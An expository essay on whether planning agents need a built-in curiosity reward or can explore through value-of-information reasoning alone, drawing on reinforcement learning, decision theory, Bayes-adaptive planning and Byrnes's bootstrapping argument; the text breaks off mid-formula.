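# Does a planning agent need a built-in curiosity reward, or is the value of information enough?

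## Two reasons an agent might seek information

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Few agents start with complete knowledge of their world, so they have to use some of their actions to find things out. Suppose a robot is looking for a spare battery in a building it has never entered before, and it stops to open an unmarked door. Its designers may have set it up to earn reward whenever it meets something new, and a closed door is a good place to look for something new. Or it may earn nothing for novelty and have opened the door because the battery might be in there.

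The robot that earns reward for novelty has a *curiosity reward*, a term in its reward function that rewards novelty, surprise or learning for its own sake. The robot that only wants the battery uses *instrumental exploration*: it seeks information because it expects the information to help with something else. Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent needs a curiosity reward, or whether wanting the battery and planning well would be enough.

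Philosophers and psychologists have the same disagreement about animals. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, defends the view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake, and not just as a way to get food and other primary rewards. Nagel also asks why an octopus would need such a desire if hunger plus trial and error could teach it what it has to know.

An observer might be able to tell the two robots apart by changing the circumstances, though not by watching one door open. Suppose someone hands each robot a battery. The instrumental explorer now has no reason to open more doors, unless it has some further use for knowing the building, while the curious robot has as much reason as before. Or suppose the building has a hundred doors, all leading to similar closets. The curious robot should lose interest as closets stop being new, but the instrumental explorer should keep opening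 doors as long as each closet has a fair chance of holding the battery.

### Reward, learned value and goals

In everyday talk about what an agent "wants", people conflate three things, and this causes most of the confusion about curiosity. The three are easiest to separate in reinforcement learning, which the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines as learning what to do so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. The learner isn't told which actions are right and has to discover them by trying.

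The *reward function* is the rule that produces the number. It is usually a tiny part of the code, but it has enormous effects. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design*, illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games. Training makes an agent of that type better and better at winning if it gets +1 for a win and –1 for a loss, but better and better at losing if the two signs are swapped and nothing else changes. *Task reward* is reward for the outcome the designer wants, such as the +1 for a win, as opposed to a curiosity reward.

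*Value* is about the future. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the expected amount, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a row of five cells in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal cell at one end and nothing elsewhere. If γ is 0.9 and the agent heads straight for the goal, the cell next to the goal has a value of 1, the cell before that 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. If γ is 0, only the cell next to the goal has any value, and an agent further away has no reason to prefer either direction. So a situation that has never produced a reward, such as an unmarked door,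 can still be valuable because of where it leads.

An agent has to estimate these values from experience, and the estimates can differ from the reward function. *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of the many people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but people plan with their learned estimates, and by those estimates taking the drug is bad. Some people with an addiction take medication that blunts the reward, in effect changing their reward function to match the learned value.

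A *goal* is an outcome that the agent represents and makes plans to bring about, such as having the battery. Others use the word differently. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem, and Murphy reports a stronger "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. These definitions are reasonable for the problem a designer sets, but much more doubtful for what a trained agent is trying to achieve, and Byrnes regards equating the two as a common mistake. In slides on what reward corresponds to in people, De Font Reaulx attributes the difficulty to two conflicting demands on reward, that it be simple enough to match an innate signal that updates the learner and that it also be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

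An agent may seek information because its reward function directly rewards doing so, or because the information helps it reach another goal, as when a robot checks behind a particular door to find a battery. Learned value is harder to classify. A robot that has often found useful things behind doors may come to value opening them without working out each time what it might gain. This looks like curiosity for its own sake, even though no curiosity reward produced it. Byrnes's *The Technical Alignment Problem* (revised 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the wish to stay alive. One person wants to live because life is wonderful, while another is old, sick and exhausted but refuses to die before finishing a novel. Byrnes adds that humans could likewise desire knowledge for itself or as a means to something else, and leaves open whether the genome installs that desire.

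### Exploring and exploiting

*Exploration* is acting to learn something while giving up some immediate reward. *Exploitation* is using what one already knows. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent that does only one of them will fail, because it has to prefer actions that have worked before but can find them only by trying new ones. When outcomes are partly random, trying an action once is not enough. In one of their examples, which is similar to the unmarked door, a mobile robot that collects trash decides whether to enter a new room in search of more or start back towards its charger, based on its battery level and how easily it has found the charger in the past.

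The crudest way to get exploration is to add randomness. Under the "ε-greedy" rule, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. In an example of Murphy's with two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking one 5% of the time. It does so whether its reward estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1, which is wasteful in the first case. "Boltzmann exploration" makes the choice depend on the gap between the estimates. At the setting Murphy uses, the agent almost never takes the worse action when the estimates are 1 and 9, and takes it 45% of the time when they are 4.9 and 5.1. If a robot opens a door because of either rule, neither of the two explanations applies, since it opened the door more or less by accident.

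A curiosity reward gives the agent an incentive to explore instead of leaving exploration to accident. In the simplest version, which Murphy calls an exploration bonus, the designer adds an extra amount to the ordinary reward, and this amount is large when the agent has seldom tried a given action in a given situation. Other versions reward surprise or progress in learning. In each case the agent still maximizes reward, and it explores because exploring now adds to its reward.

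Instrumental exploration needs no extra reward term, but it requires a more capable agent. The clearest case is a *model-based agent*, which predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses by comparing them. A model-free agent instead learns by trial and error which actions tend to earn reward, without predicting what they will lead to. If the robot's model includes what the robot doesn't know, the robot can predict that opening the door will show it what is in the room and that it will search better afterwards. It may then choose to open the door for the task reward alone. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the Bayesian version of this principle, in which the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and values a reduction in uncertainty only for the future reward it may bring. The *value of information* is how much better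 the agent expects to do if it learns something before deciding, and decision theory has an exact formula for it.

Having a memory is not enough to make an agent seek information. Murphy notes that agents whose neural networks carry information from one step to the next typically do not plan to gather information because they don't explicitly represent their uncertainty, although such behavior can arise with the right training.

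### Learning and steering in the brain

The best-known argument that a curiosity reward is necessary comes from a theory of the brain. Byrnes, described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two interacting systems. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and, by Byrnes's estimate, makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain's volume. It starts out knowing nothing, like a randomly initialized neural network, and becomes useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem is small and mostly hardwired, and consists essentially of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It supplies the innate rewards that shape what the Learning Subsystem learns, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. The Learning Subsystem holds both everything the animal learns about the world and the concepts from which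 the animal builds explicit goals. Byrnes concedes that even describing the brain as doing reinforcement learning is controversial, partly because neuroscientists disagree about how broadly to use the term.

If that is roughly right, curiosity is an obvious candidate for the Steering Subsystem. An animal that knows nothing has no plans that information could improve, so it is hard to see how its plans could make it want information. An innate reward could do so from the first day. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks that artificial agents that learn from scratch may need a built-in curiosity drive to become powerful. This is the *bootstrapping argument*.

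Curiosity would be an unusual innate reward, though. Most reward functions in the field depend on events an outsider could observe, such as winning a game. Byrnes cites curiosity as one of the rare textbook exceptions. A reward for novelty depends on what the agent already knows, since the same closet is new only once. In a brain, the Steering Subsystem would therefore need some signal from the Learning Subsystem about how surprising or informative the current situation is.

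Wanting surprise is different from being able to learn from it. A system can correct its predictions every time they fail without ever acting to make them fail. Nagel defends natural curiosity but accepts that a creature that moves about only to satisfy hunger and thirst will still learn whenever events violate its expectations. In Nagel's view, curiosity makes this learning faster.

### Exploring in training and seeking information in use

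What makes an agent explore may differ between training and use. During training, reward changes the agent, and exploration determines what experience it can learn from. Once in use, the agent may have to find out something that its training never covered, and the mechanism that made it explore in training may be gone. Designers can shrink the ε of the ε-greedy rule to zero over time, and they could delete a curiosity reward too. Byrnes expects that they could probably do so once an agent is intelligent enough, and that its capabilities would eventually improve as a result. So Byrnes can hold that an agent needs a curiosity reward in training but not in use.

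AlphaZero shows that an agent can gain knowledge without a curiosity reward. It is rewarded only for winning, and Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, calls it a case of knowledge gained by a completely incurious agent. This is evidence about training, and Nagel doubts that it carries over to animals, because a chess game lasts about forty moves a side with the whole board in view, whereas an animal sees a small part of its surroundings and rarely comes across reward. AlphaZero provides very little evidence about information-seeking during play, because every piece is already visible.

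The distinction is clearest in *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn within a new one. Suppose the robot trains in thousands of buildings, with the battery in a different place each time. Inside any one building, it has to open doors to find the battery. But the training process must also discover that opening doors is a good policy, and reward can't reinforce that behavior if no early version of the robot ever tries it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this second problem "meta-exploration" and treats it separately from exploration within a task.

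Evidence about one of these times is therefore weak evidence about the other. A finished agent that looks things up only when its task requires it might still have become competent through a curiosity reward that its designers later removed. Another agent might keep seeking information long after the reward for it is gone, because deleting the term from the reward function doesn't change the agent's learned values, at least until further learning revises them.

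### Four positions

Researchers have defended four answers to the question of whether a curiosity reward is needed.

1. An agent that tracks its own uncertainty and plans with it, like the Bayes-optimal agents in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), already seeks information to the extent that it expects the information to pay, so a curiosity reward is unnecessary.
2. An agent that starts from nothing cannot yet see what information is worth, so according to Byrnes its designers probably have to supply a curiosity reward early in training, and can probably remove it later.
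3. A *bounded agent*, one that cannot compute the best plan because its time, memory or model is limited, may earn more task reward if its designers add a curiosity reward to compensate, an idea that goes back to work by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg.
4. Exploration can emerge from training on task reward alone, according to Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, provided that the environment has recurring structure, the agent has a memory, and training credits early choices with payoffs that arrive much later.

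## The case that planning is enough

A robot that opens an unmarked door only because it wants a battery has to judge whether looking is worth the effort. Decision theory gives it a way to calculate this, called the value of information. Researchers who think a curiosity reward is unnecessary extend that calculation from single decisions to long plans.

### The price of an answer

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the calculation in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what its rivals would bid. Suppose a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The most the company should pay is the difference between what it expects to earn with the answer and what it expects to earn without it:

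VOI = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ E[U | a, e] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here a is an available action, e is something the agent might learn, and U is how good the outcome is. The last term is the expected U of the best action given what the agent knows now. The term before it is the expected U when the agent learns e first and then chooses the best action. The formula averages this over every possible e because the agent doesn't yet know which one it will learn.

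Suppose the robot has time to search only one closet, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the battery is in the left one and a 30% chance that it is in the right one. Without further information, it goes left and succeeds 70% of the time. A sign showing the correct closet would raise this to 100%, so reading the sign is worth 0.3 batteries. Now suppose that instead of the sign there is a note that will either raise the robot's probability for the left closet to 90% or lower it to 60%. The robot would learn something from the note, but it would go left in either case, so the note is worth nothing. A reward for learning itself would still give the robot a reason to read it.

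AI assistants face the same choice when a user makes a vague request. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that keeps several guesses about what the user means. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much the answer would improve its final action, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. The paper compares REVOIR with a version that favors questions expected to reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, that version and another uncertainty-reducing method came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On cooking tasks with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model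 fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

The users in these tests were simulated, and none of the methods used a curiosity reward during training. So the results bear on how a finished system should choose its questions, and they favor Howard's measure over uncertainty reduction for that purpose. They also show that ordinary reasoning doesn't automatically include calculating Howard's measure. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let standard reasoning models spend more effort on a request, the models tended to ask fewer clarifying questions.

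### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

The note about the closets had no value, but it didn't have negative value either. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of information is never negative if the information is free and the reasoner is ideal. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts the problem Good was answering. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly measures how strongly its own evidence supports the conclusion. Good answered that people who act on more evidence can expect to do better. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

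The proof is short. Let the H's be the ways the world might be, the E's the possible results of an observation, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true. An agent that doesn't look must choose one act to cover every result, so it expects

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

An agent that looks can choose a separate act for each result, so it expects

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The only change is where the maximum is taken. The agent that looks can always choose the same act as the other agent whatever it sees, so it does at least as well. It does strictly better unless a single act is best for every result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total national income. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately will do at least as well as choosing one for the whole country.

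The theorem has several conditions. Looking must take no money or time, cause no missed opportunities, and leave unchanged the facts that determine whether the acts succeed. The agent has to maximize expected utility, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and know in advance that it will do both. The possible observations also have to divide the possibilities into groups that don't overlap, so that the agent always learns which group contains the true one.

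Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample to the Bayesian lore, described by Wheeler, that apparent exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance narrows the direction only to three neighboring ones. You may buy a bet that the hand is on an odd number or a bet that it is on an even number, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. Before looking, you should decline both. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. You would buy the losing bet at every other position too. The observations overlap, and you can't tell which one you have made.

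Philosophers dispute whether perception ever works like this, and an engineer can often avoid the problem by giving an agent a sensor with a fixed list of distinct readings. Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample concerns people who dislike variability in their prospects even when the average is the same. Some theories of rational choice permit that preference, and under them a rational person may refuse free information. Neither exception weakens the case for instrumental exploration much, since designers can choose both the sensors and the decision rule.

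The more serious limitation is that exploring usually uses up resources, such as the time and battery charge the robot needs to open a door. Good's theorem guarantees that what the robot learns has a value of at least zero, but not that this value outweighs the resources used. To compare the two, the robot has to work out how the information will affect many later decisions, some of which will produce further information.

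### Planning over beliefs

The standard tool for planning many steps ahead is the Bellman equation. When an agent knows how its environment works, the equation is

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a situation is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. An agent that can solve this equation for every situation has an optimal plan. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives three conditions for the equation to hold: the situation contains everything from the past that matters for the future, the total return breaks down into contributions from each step, and the way the agent averages over uncertainty fits both the dynamics and the returns.

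An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not meet the condition about the past, because its best action depends on what it has already seen. A robot facing a closed closet door should act differently if it has already found nine similar closets empty, even though its physical situation is the same. The solution is to include the agent's beliefs in the description of its situation. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls these enlarged situations "hyperstates", and planning with them is now called *Bayes-adaptive planning*.

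It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities the agent gives to the ways the world might be before it has evidence. Call each of these ways θ. At any later time the agent has a *belief state* b, its current probabilities over the θ's. To predict what will follow an action, the agent averages the predictions of all the θ's, weighting each by its probability:

P(o | s, b, a) = Σθ b(θ) P(o | s, a, θ)

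Here o is everything the agent observes after acting, that is, its reward r and its new situation s′. The agent can also compute what it would believe after each possible observation, by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) P(o | s, a, θ) / P(o | s, b, a)

It now has rules for how both its situation and its beliefs will change, and one Bellman equation covers the two together:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | s, b, a) [ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

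The only rewards in this equation are task rewards. Information matters because the action changes b into b′, and better-informed beliefs lead to better later choices. If knowing what is in a closet would improve the rest of the search, V(s′, b′) is higher on average after opening the door, which gives the agent a reason to open it. Knowledge that would not change any later choice adds no value. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) note in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that such an agent needs no separate reasoning about when to explore and when to exploit, because comparing long-term rewards already determines which to do.

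In the control problem of *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026), one parameter of the system is unknown, and the belief state has only two dimensions. Each input incurs a loss now and also determines how much the next measurement will reveal, and the equation accounts for both effects.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that acting greedily in the enlarged problem gives the best course of action in the original one. So an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected task reward will still explore if it accounts for future learning when estimating that reward.

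### A safe option and an unknown one

A small example shows this. An agent chooses between two options at each of a fixed number of steps. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown option gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and at first the agent considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent's only objective is its total reward, without discounting.

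With these beliefs, the expected payoff of the unknown option after k successes in n tries is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, which is 0.1 below the safe option's payoff. One success raises it to 2/3, one failure lowers it to 1/3, and two successes in a row raise it to 3/4.

If there are two steps, trying the unknown option first gives an average reward of 0.5. Half the time it succeeds, and the agent then uses it again for an expected 0.667. The other half of the time it fails, and the agent takes the safe 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + ½(0.667) + ½(0.6) = 1.133. Taking the safe option twice gives 1.2, so the agent doesn't explore.

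With three steps, two remain after the first try. If that try succeeds, the agent tries the unknown option again, for an expected reward of 0.667. This second try succeeds with probability 2/3, in which case the last step is worth 0.75. If it fails, the unknown option's expected reward falls back to 1/2, so the agent takes the safe 0.6. The two steps are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔(0.75) + ⅓(0.6) = 1.367. If the first try fails, the agent plays safe twice for 1.2. In total, exploring is worth 0.5 + ½(1.367) + ½(1.2) = 1.783, slightly less than the 1.8 from always playing safe.

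With four steps, a success on the first try leaves three. The next try is again worth 0.667. If it succeeds, the remaining two steps are worth 1.5, and if it fails, the agent plays safe for 1.2. The three steps are therefore worth 0.667 + ⅔(1.5) + ⅓(1.2) = 2.067. If the first try fails, the agent plays safe for three steps, worth 1.8. Exploring is worth 0.5 + ½(2.067) + ½(1.8) = 2.433, while always playing safe yields 2.4, so the agent tries the unknown option.

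| Steps | Always safe | Try once, then stick with one option | Try first, then keep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.767 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.433 |

The agent knows equally little at the start in all three cases. It begins exploring at four steps because its *horizon*, the number of future steps whose reward counts in its plan, is then long enough for the reward gained from the information to outweigh the reward given up to get it. The third column shows the result if the agent learns from its first try but then has to stick with one option. At four steps this exactly ties with playing safe, so the whole advantage of exploring comes from the agent foreseeing that it could also learn from its second try and change its choice again.

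The value of perfect information, which Howard illustrated with a clairvoyant, is an upper limit on what exploration could be worth here. If the agent knew the true probability from the start, it would use the safe option whenever that probability was below 0.6 and the unknown one otherwise. It would then earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 per step on average. That is 0.08 more than the safe option's 0.6, so perfect information is worth 0.32 over four steps and 80 over a thousand.

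A curiosity reward can make the agent explore when the information is useless. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for the first use of an untried option. The agent will then try the unknown option even with only one step left, losing 0.1 of task reward on average. The agent without the bonus can also go wrong. If its first try in the four-step case fails, it never tries the unknown option again, even though that option might pay off 90% of the time. It explores as much as its probabilities justify, which doesn't guarantee that it learns how often the option pays off.

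Guez and colleagues analyze a similar choice with no fixed end, in which each later reward counts 95% as much as the one before. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has the beliefs it would hold after seeing 16 successes and 18 failures, so it expects only 0.472 from the unknown option. It should still choose the unknown option, by a tiny margin of 10.088 to 10.084 in total expected reward. They check this with the option's *Gittins index*, the guaranteed reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between the two options. Here the index is 0.5044, just above the safe option's 0.5. When the options are independent, as they are here, calculating this index for each one solves the planning problem exactly. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* uses the indices to approximate harder problems, where the exact calculation takes too much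 computation.

### Planners that do not foresee their own learning

An agent needs more than a model to do this. Suppose another agent faces the same two options but plans using only its best guess, that the unknown option pays off half the time. It compares 0.5 with the safe option's 0.6 and plays safe at every step. It gets no new evidence, so its guess stays the same even after a thousand steps. If its initial guess had been 0.7, it would have tried the unknown option and soon found out if the guess was too high. Such an agent corrects an overestimate only because acting on it happens to produce evidence, so it may never correct an underestimate.

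Engineers call this approach *certainty equivalence*. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as estimating a model from data and then planning as if the estimate were true. The textbook uses it as a baseline throughout its reinforcement learning chapter and finds it surprisingly competitive. This is probably because many systems generate informative data just by operating. The method should do worst where useful evidence comes only from actions that currently look bad.

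A planning agent also needs to account for how its actions could change its uncertainty, beyond keeping track of that uncertainty. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives an example in which it is unknown how strongly a system responds to a control signal. A certainty-equivalent controller uses its average estimate of that strength and may send useless signals if the estimate is poor. Another controller includes its current uncertainty in the calculation, but not how its signals could change that uncertainty. The more uncertain it is, the weaker the signals it sends. Very weak signals reveal almost nothing about how the system responds, so the controller stays uncertain, keeps its signals weak, and can fail to learn anything.

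The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum addressed this problem around 1960. He called it *dual control* because each action both steers the system and affects what the controller will know. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse later worked out when a controller can safely ignore the second effect. For linear systems with quadratic costs, they showed that certainty equivalence is optimal if the control does not affect how accurate later estimates will be. They also thought the converse held, but Derpich and Yüksel found a flaw in the proof and gave a counterexample.

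The same condition limits what a built-in preference for information can do. In active inference, a theory that explains behavior as minimizing free energy, the agent's objective includes a term for expected information gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) links a constant information-gain term to the absence of a dual effect. If every action is equally informative, the term adds the same amount to each and can't change which is best, so agents with and without it behave alike.

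Some of the best-known planning systems don't account for what they will learn. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, which learns a model of the game, choose moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) notes that this method was designed for planning with the true rules. When the model or the value estimates are learned, the search treats a prediction based on thousands of examples the same as one based on none, so it can't plan a long sequence of moves to reach an unfamiliar situation. The paper proposes carrying the uncertainty through the search and favoring actions that might turn out to be very good.

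AlphaZero and MuZero need a source of exploration besides planning during training because they lack the part of the calculation that gives information its value. This doesn't show that planners in general need one.

### Approximating the ideal planner

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Duff notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the horizon, because each sequence of actions and observations can lead to a different belief. But planners can approximate the calculation while keeping its main idea. Later sections cover whether this growth rules out the method for realistic problems and what happens when the prior is bad.

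Guez and colleagues did this with an algorithm called BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning). Before each simulation, the algorithm draws one complete version of the world from the agent's current beliefs. It then simulates a sequence of actions as if that version were true. At each point in the sequence, it records the total reward, indexed by everything the agent would have seen so far. After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average total reward.

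The agent never has to update its beliefs during a simulation, which saves a lot of computation. The simulations that reach a given point already reflect the updated beliefs. In the safe-or-unknown example, the algorithm would draw a payoff probability between 0 and 1 for each simulation. Simulations with a higher probability succeed more often, so they make up more of those that reach "tried once, succeeded". The average probability among them is 2/3, exactly what Bayes' rule gives. Guez and colleagues prove that this match holds in general and that the algorithm's choices approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. They also save time by drawing only the details of the world that a simulation uses, which made planning 35 times faster in one maze.

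The algorithm's exploration bonus applies only inside the search, where it makes the planner simulate neglected actions more often. The value estimates are still averages of simulated task reward, and the agent gets no extra reward for novelty in the real environment.

One competing algorithm plans with the average model and adds a bonus reward for actions it has seldom tried, which makes it a certainty-equivalent planner with a simple curiosity reward. BAMCP and this bonus method scored practically the same on a small problem with nine states, at 387.6 and 386. On a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarding cell, BAMCP scored 32.7 and the bonus method 10. In a maze with three flags to collect, the scores were 965 and 185. The bonus method also worked best with a different size of bonus for each problem, while BAMCP used the same settings throughout.

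The comparison shows that an agent can explore well in practice, not just in a four-step example, with only task reward and a plan that accounts for what it will learn. These are small problems, though, and because the two methods differ in how well they plan as well as in whether they have a bonus, the comparison can't show that adding a bonus to BAMCP would hurt it.

### Soares on the benefits of curiosity

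Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general argument in his essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He often meets people who assume that an AI must be curious as humans are, because a mind without curiosity couldn't learn. Some of them also suggest that a curious AI would keep humans around because there is so much to find out about them.

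Soares compares this to the idea that an AI must have a survival instinct. An AI does have to survive to achieve anything, since you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, as Stuart Russell put it. It doesn't need to fear death, though. Humans avoid trucks partly by instinct, but an AI could work out that being hit by one would prevent it from fetching the coffee, and reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks.

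According to Soares, people run together three things when they talk about curiosity:

1. something enjoyable that humans care about for its own sake;
2. a drive that evolution gave humans because it produced useful behavior;
3. the behavior itself, such as noticing surprises and investigating them until they make sense.

Soares accepts that a capable AI will probably need to behave curiously. It has to notice when its expectations fail and pay attention until it has a better theory. But it doesn't follow that the AI will value curiosity for its own sake, and Soares thinks it probably won't. Soares adds that even an AI with a curiosity drive could find more efficient ways to satisfy it than keeping humans around.

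The safe-or-unknown agent is a small example of what Soares has in mind. It takes a short-term loss to investigate something, though it has no drive to investigate and doesn't enjoy it. A single example like this refutes the claim that the behavior requires the drive. It doesn't show that a powerful AI will lack the drive, and Soares explicitly allows that an AI might develop something like it. The essay is about which inferences are valid, and Soares says little in it about how engineers will build such systems.

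A long comment under the essay adds that animals have to learn individually within a short life, while robots can share their experience. Each robot in a fleet could be given a different theory of the world and act on it without question until the robot succeeded or broke down. The fleet would learn a lot, though no robot in it would be curious. The commenter also predicts that an agent trained to explore optimally might look curious to a naive observer, but then show no interest at all where information wouldn't be useful to it. Another commenter agrees that a superintelligent planner could seek information purely as a means, but asks how an AI would get to that point without a curiosity drive.

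## The case for a built-in curiosity reward

Soares has in mind an AI that already has goals, a model of the world and enough experience to know that investigating surprises is useful. The commenter asked how an AI would get to that point, and Byrnes thinks a learner probably can't unless its reward function makes it curious early on.

### The bootstrapping argument

Byrnes's argument has four premises:

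1. The agent learns from scratch. Its parameters start out random, so at first it has no concepts and its actions are no better than twitches.
2. An agent can seek information as a means to an end only if it has some idea of what it is trying to achieve and some grounds for expecting that information will help.
3. In a complex environment, random actions and task reward alone will not give the agent that knowledge in a reasonable time.
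4. A reward function can direct the agent before the agent understands anything, because designers write it in advance and can measure surprise without knowing what the surprise is about.

Byrnes concludes that designers will have to include a curiosity reward early in training.

Byrnes illustrates the second premise with an AI that is trying to invent a better solar cell. If the AI already knows a lot about the world and about itself, it will look for new information, and even surprises, because it has learned from experience that this helps with inventions. People similarly read very dull books to get something else they want. Early in training, though, the AI doesn't know what a solar cell is, and it has no basis for preferring a physics textbook to a phone book.

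Because of the first premise, Byrnes and the defenders of planning are partly talking about different agents. The ideal planner of the previous section starts with a good deal of knowledge, since it has a prior and a procedure for calculating the value of information. Whether anyone could supply a suitable prior for a realistic world is a separate dispute.

The third premise needs the most evidence, because agents can learn many useful habits from task reward alone. In Byrnes's own example, a chess program needs no special reward for keeping its queen, because it learns from wins and losses that losing the queen is usually bad. An agent could learn in the same way that finding things out is usually good, but this depends on how often it gets reward. Every chess game ends in a result, however badly both sides play, so even random games give some evidence about which moves win. A robot that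 gets reward only for reaching a battery many rooms away may wander for a very long time without getting any, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested an agent that started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the furthest room, and nothing otherwise. With only this reward, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial. When the researchers added a reward for prediction errors, the same learning algorithm typically learned to reach the goal every time.

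This is good evidence for the third premise, but it shows only that an ignorant agent needs direction from somewhere, which is a weaker conclusion than Byrnes's. A designer could also have provided that direction by giving the agent a little reward for each step towards the goal, and according to the same paper, a curiosity reward generally shouldn't help when task reward is that frequent. The practical advantage of curiosity is that designers don't have to work out new intermediate rewards for every task.

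Byrnes also doubts that curiosity alone would give an AI enough direction. A purely curious AI might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. Byrnes therefore suggests that designers may also have to reward attention to particular things, much as the human brainstem seems to draw a newborn's attention to faces.

### How designers compute a curiosity reward

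The usual method is to add the curiosity reward to the task reward with a weight η:

r = r_task + η r_curiosity

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers can shrink η during training, and that a curiosity reward that never fades can leave the agent with a worse final policy. Most of the disagreement is about how to measure r_curiosity.

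The simplest measure uses *visit counts*. If the agent has taken action a in situation s a total of N(s, a) times, it earns

r_curiosity = β / √N(s, a)

where β sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. The square root is there because an agent's uncertainty about an average shrinks at that rate as its observations accumulate, which is why some researchers regard such bonuses as a cheap approximation to ideal planning.

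Counting fails when no situation ever repeats exactly, as with images from a robot's camera. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that assigns a probability ρ to each image, and calculate the probability ρ′ that the model would assign after seeing the same image once more. The pseudo-count is

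N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 1%. If one more look would raise it to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had seen the image once before. If one more look would raise it only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. Another look at a familiar image changes the model very little, so the formula gives that image a large count.

A second kind of curiosity reward uses *prediction error*. The agent predicts the next situation s′ and earns more the less likely it thought the actual result was:

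r_curiosity = −log p(s′ | s, a)

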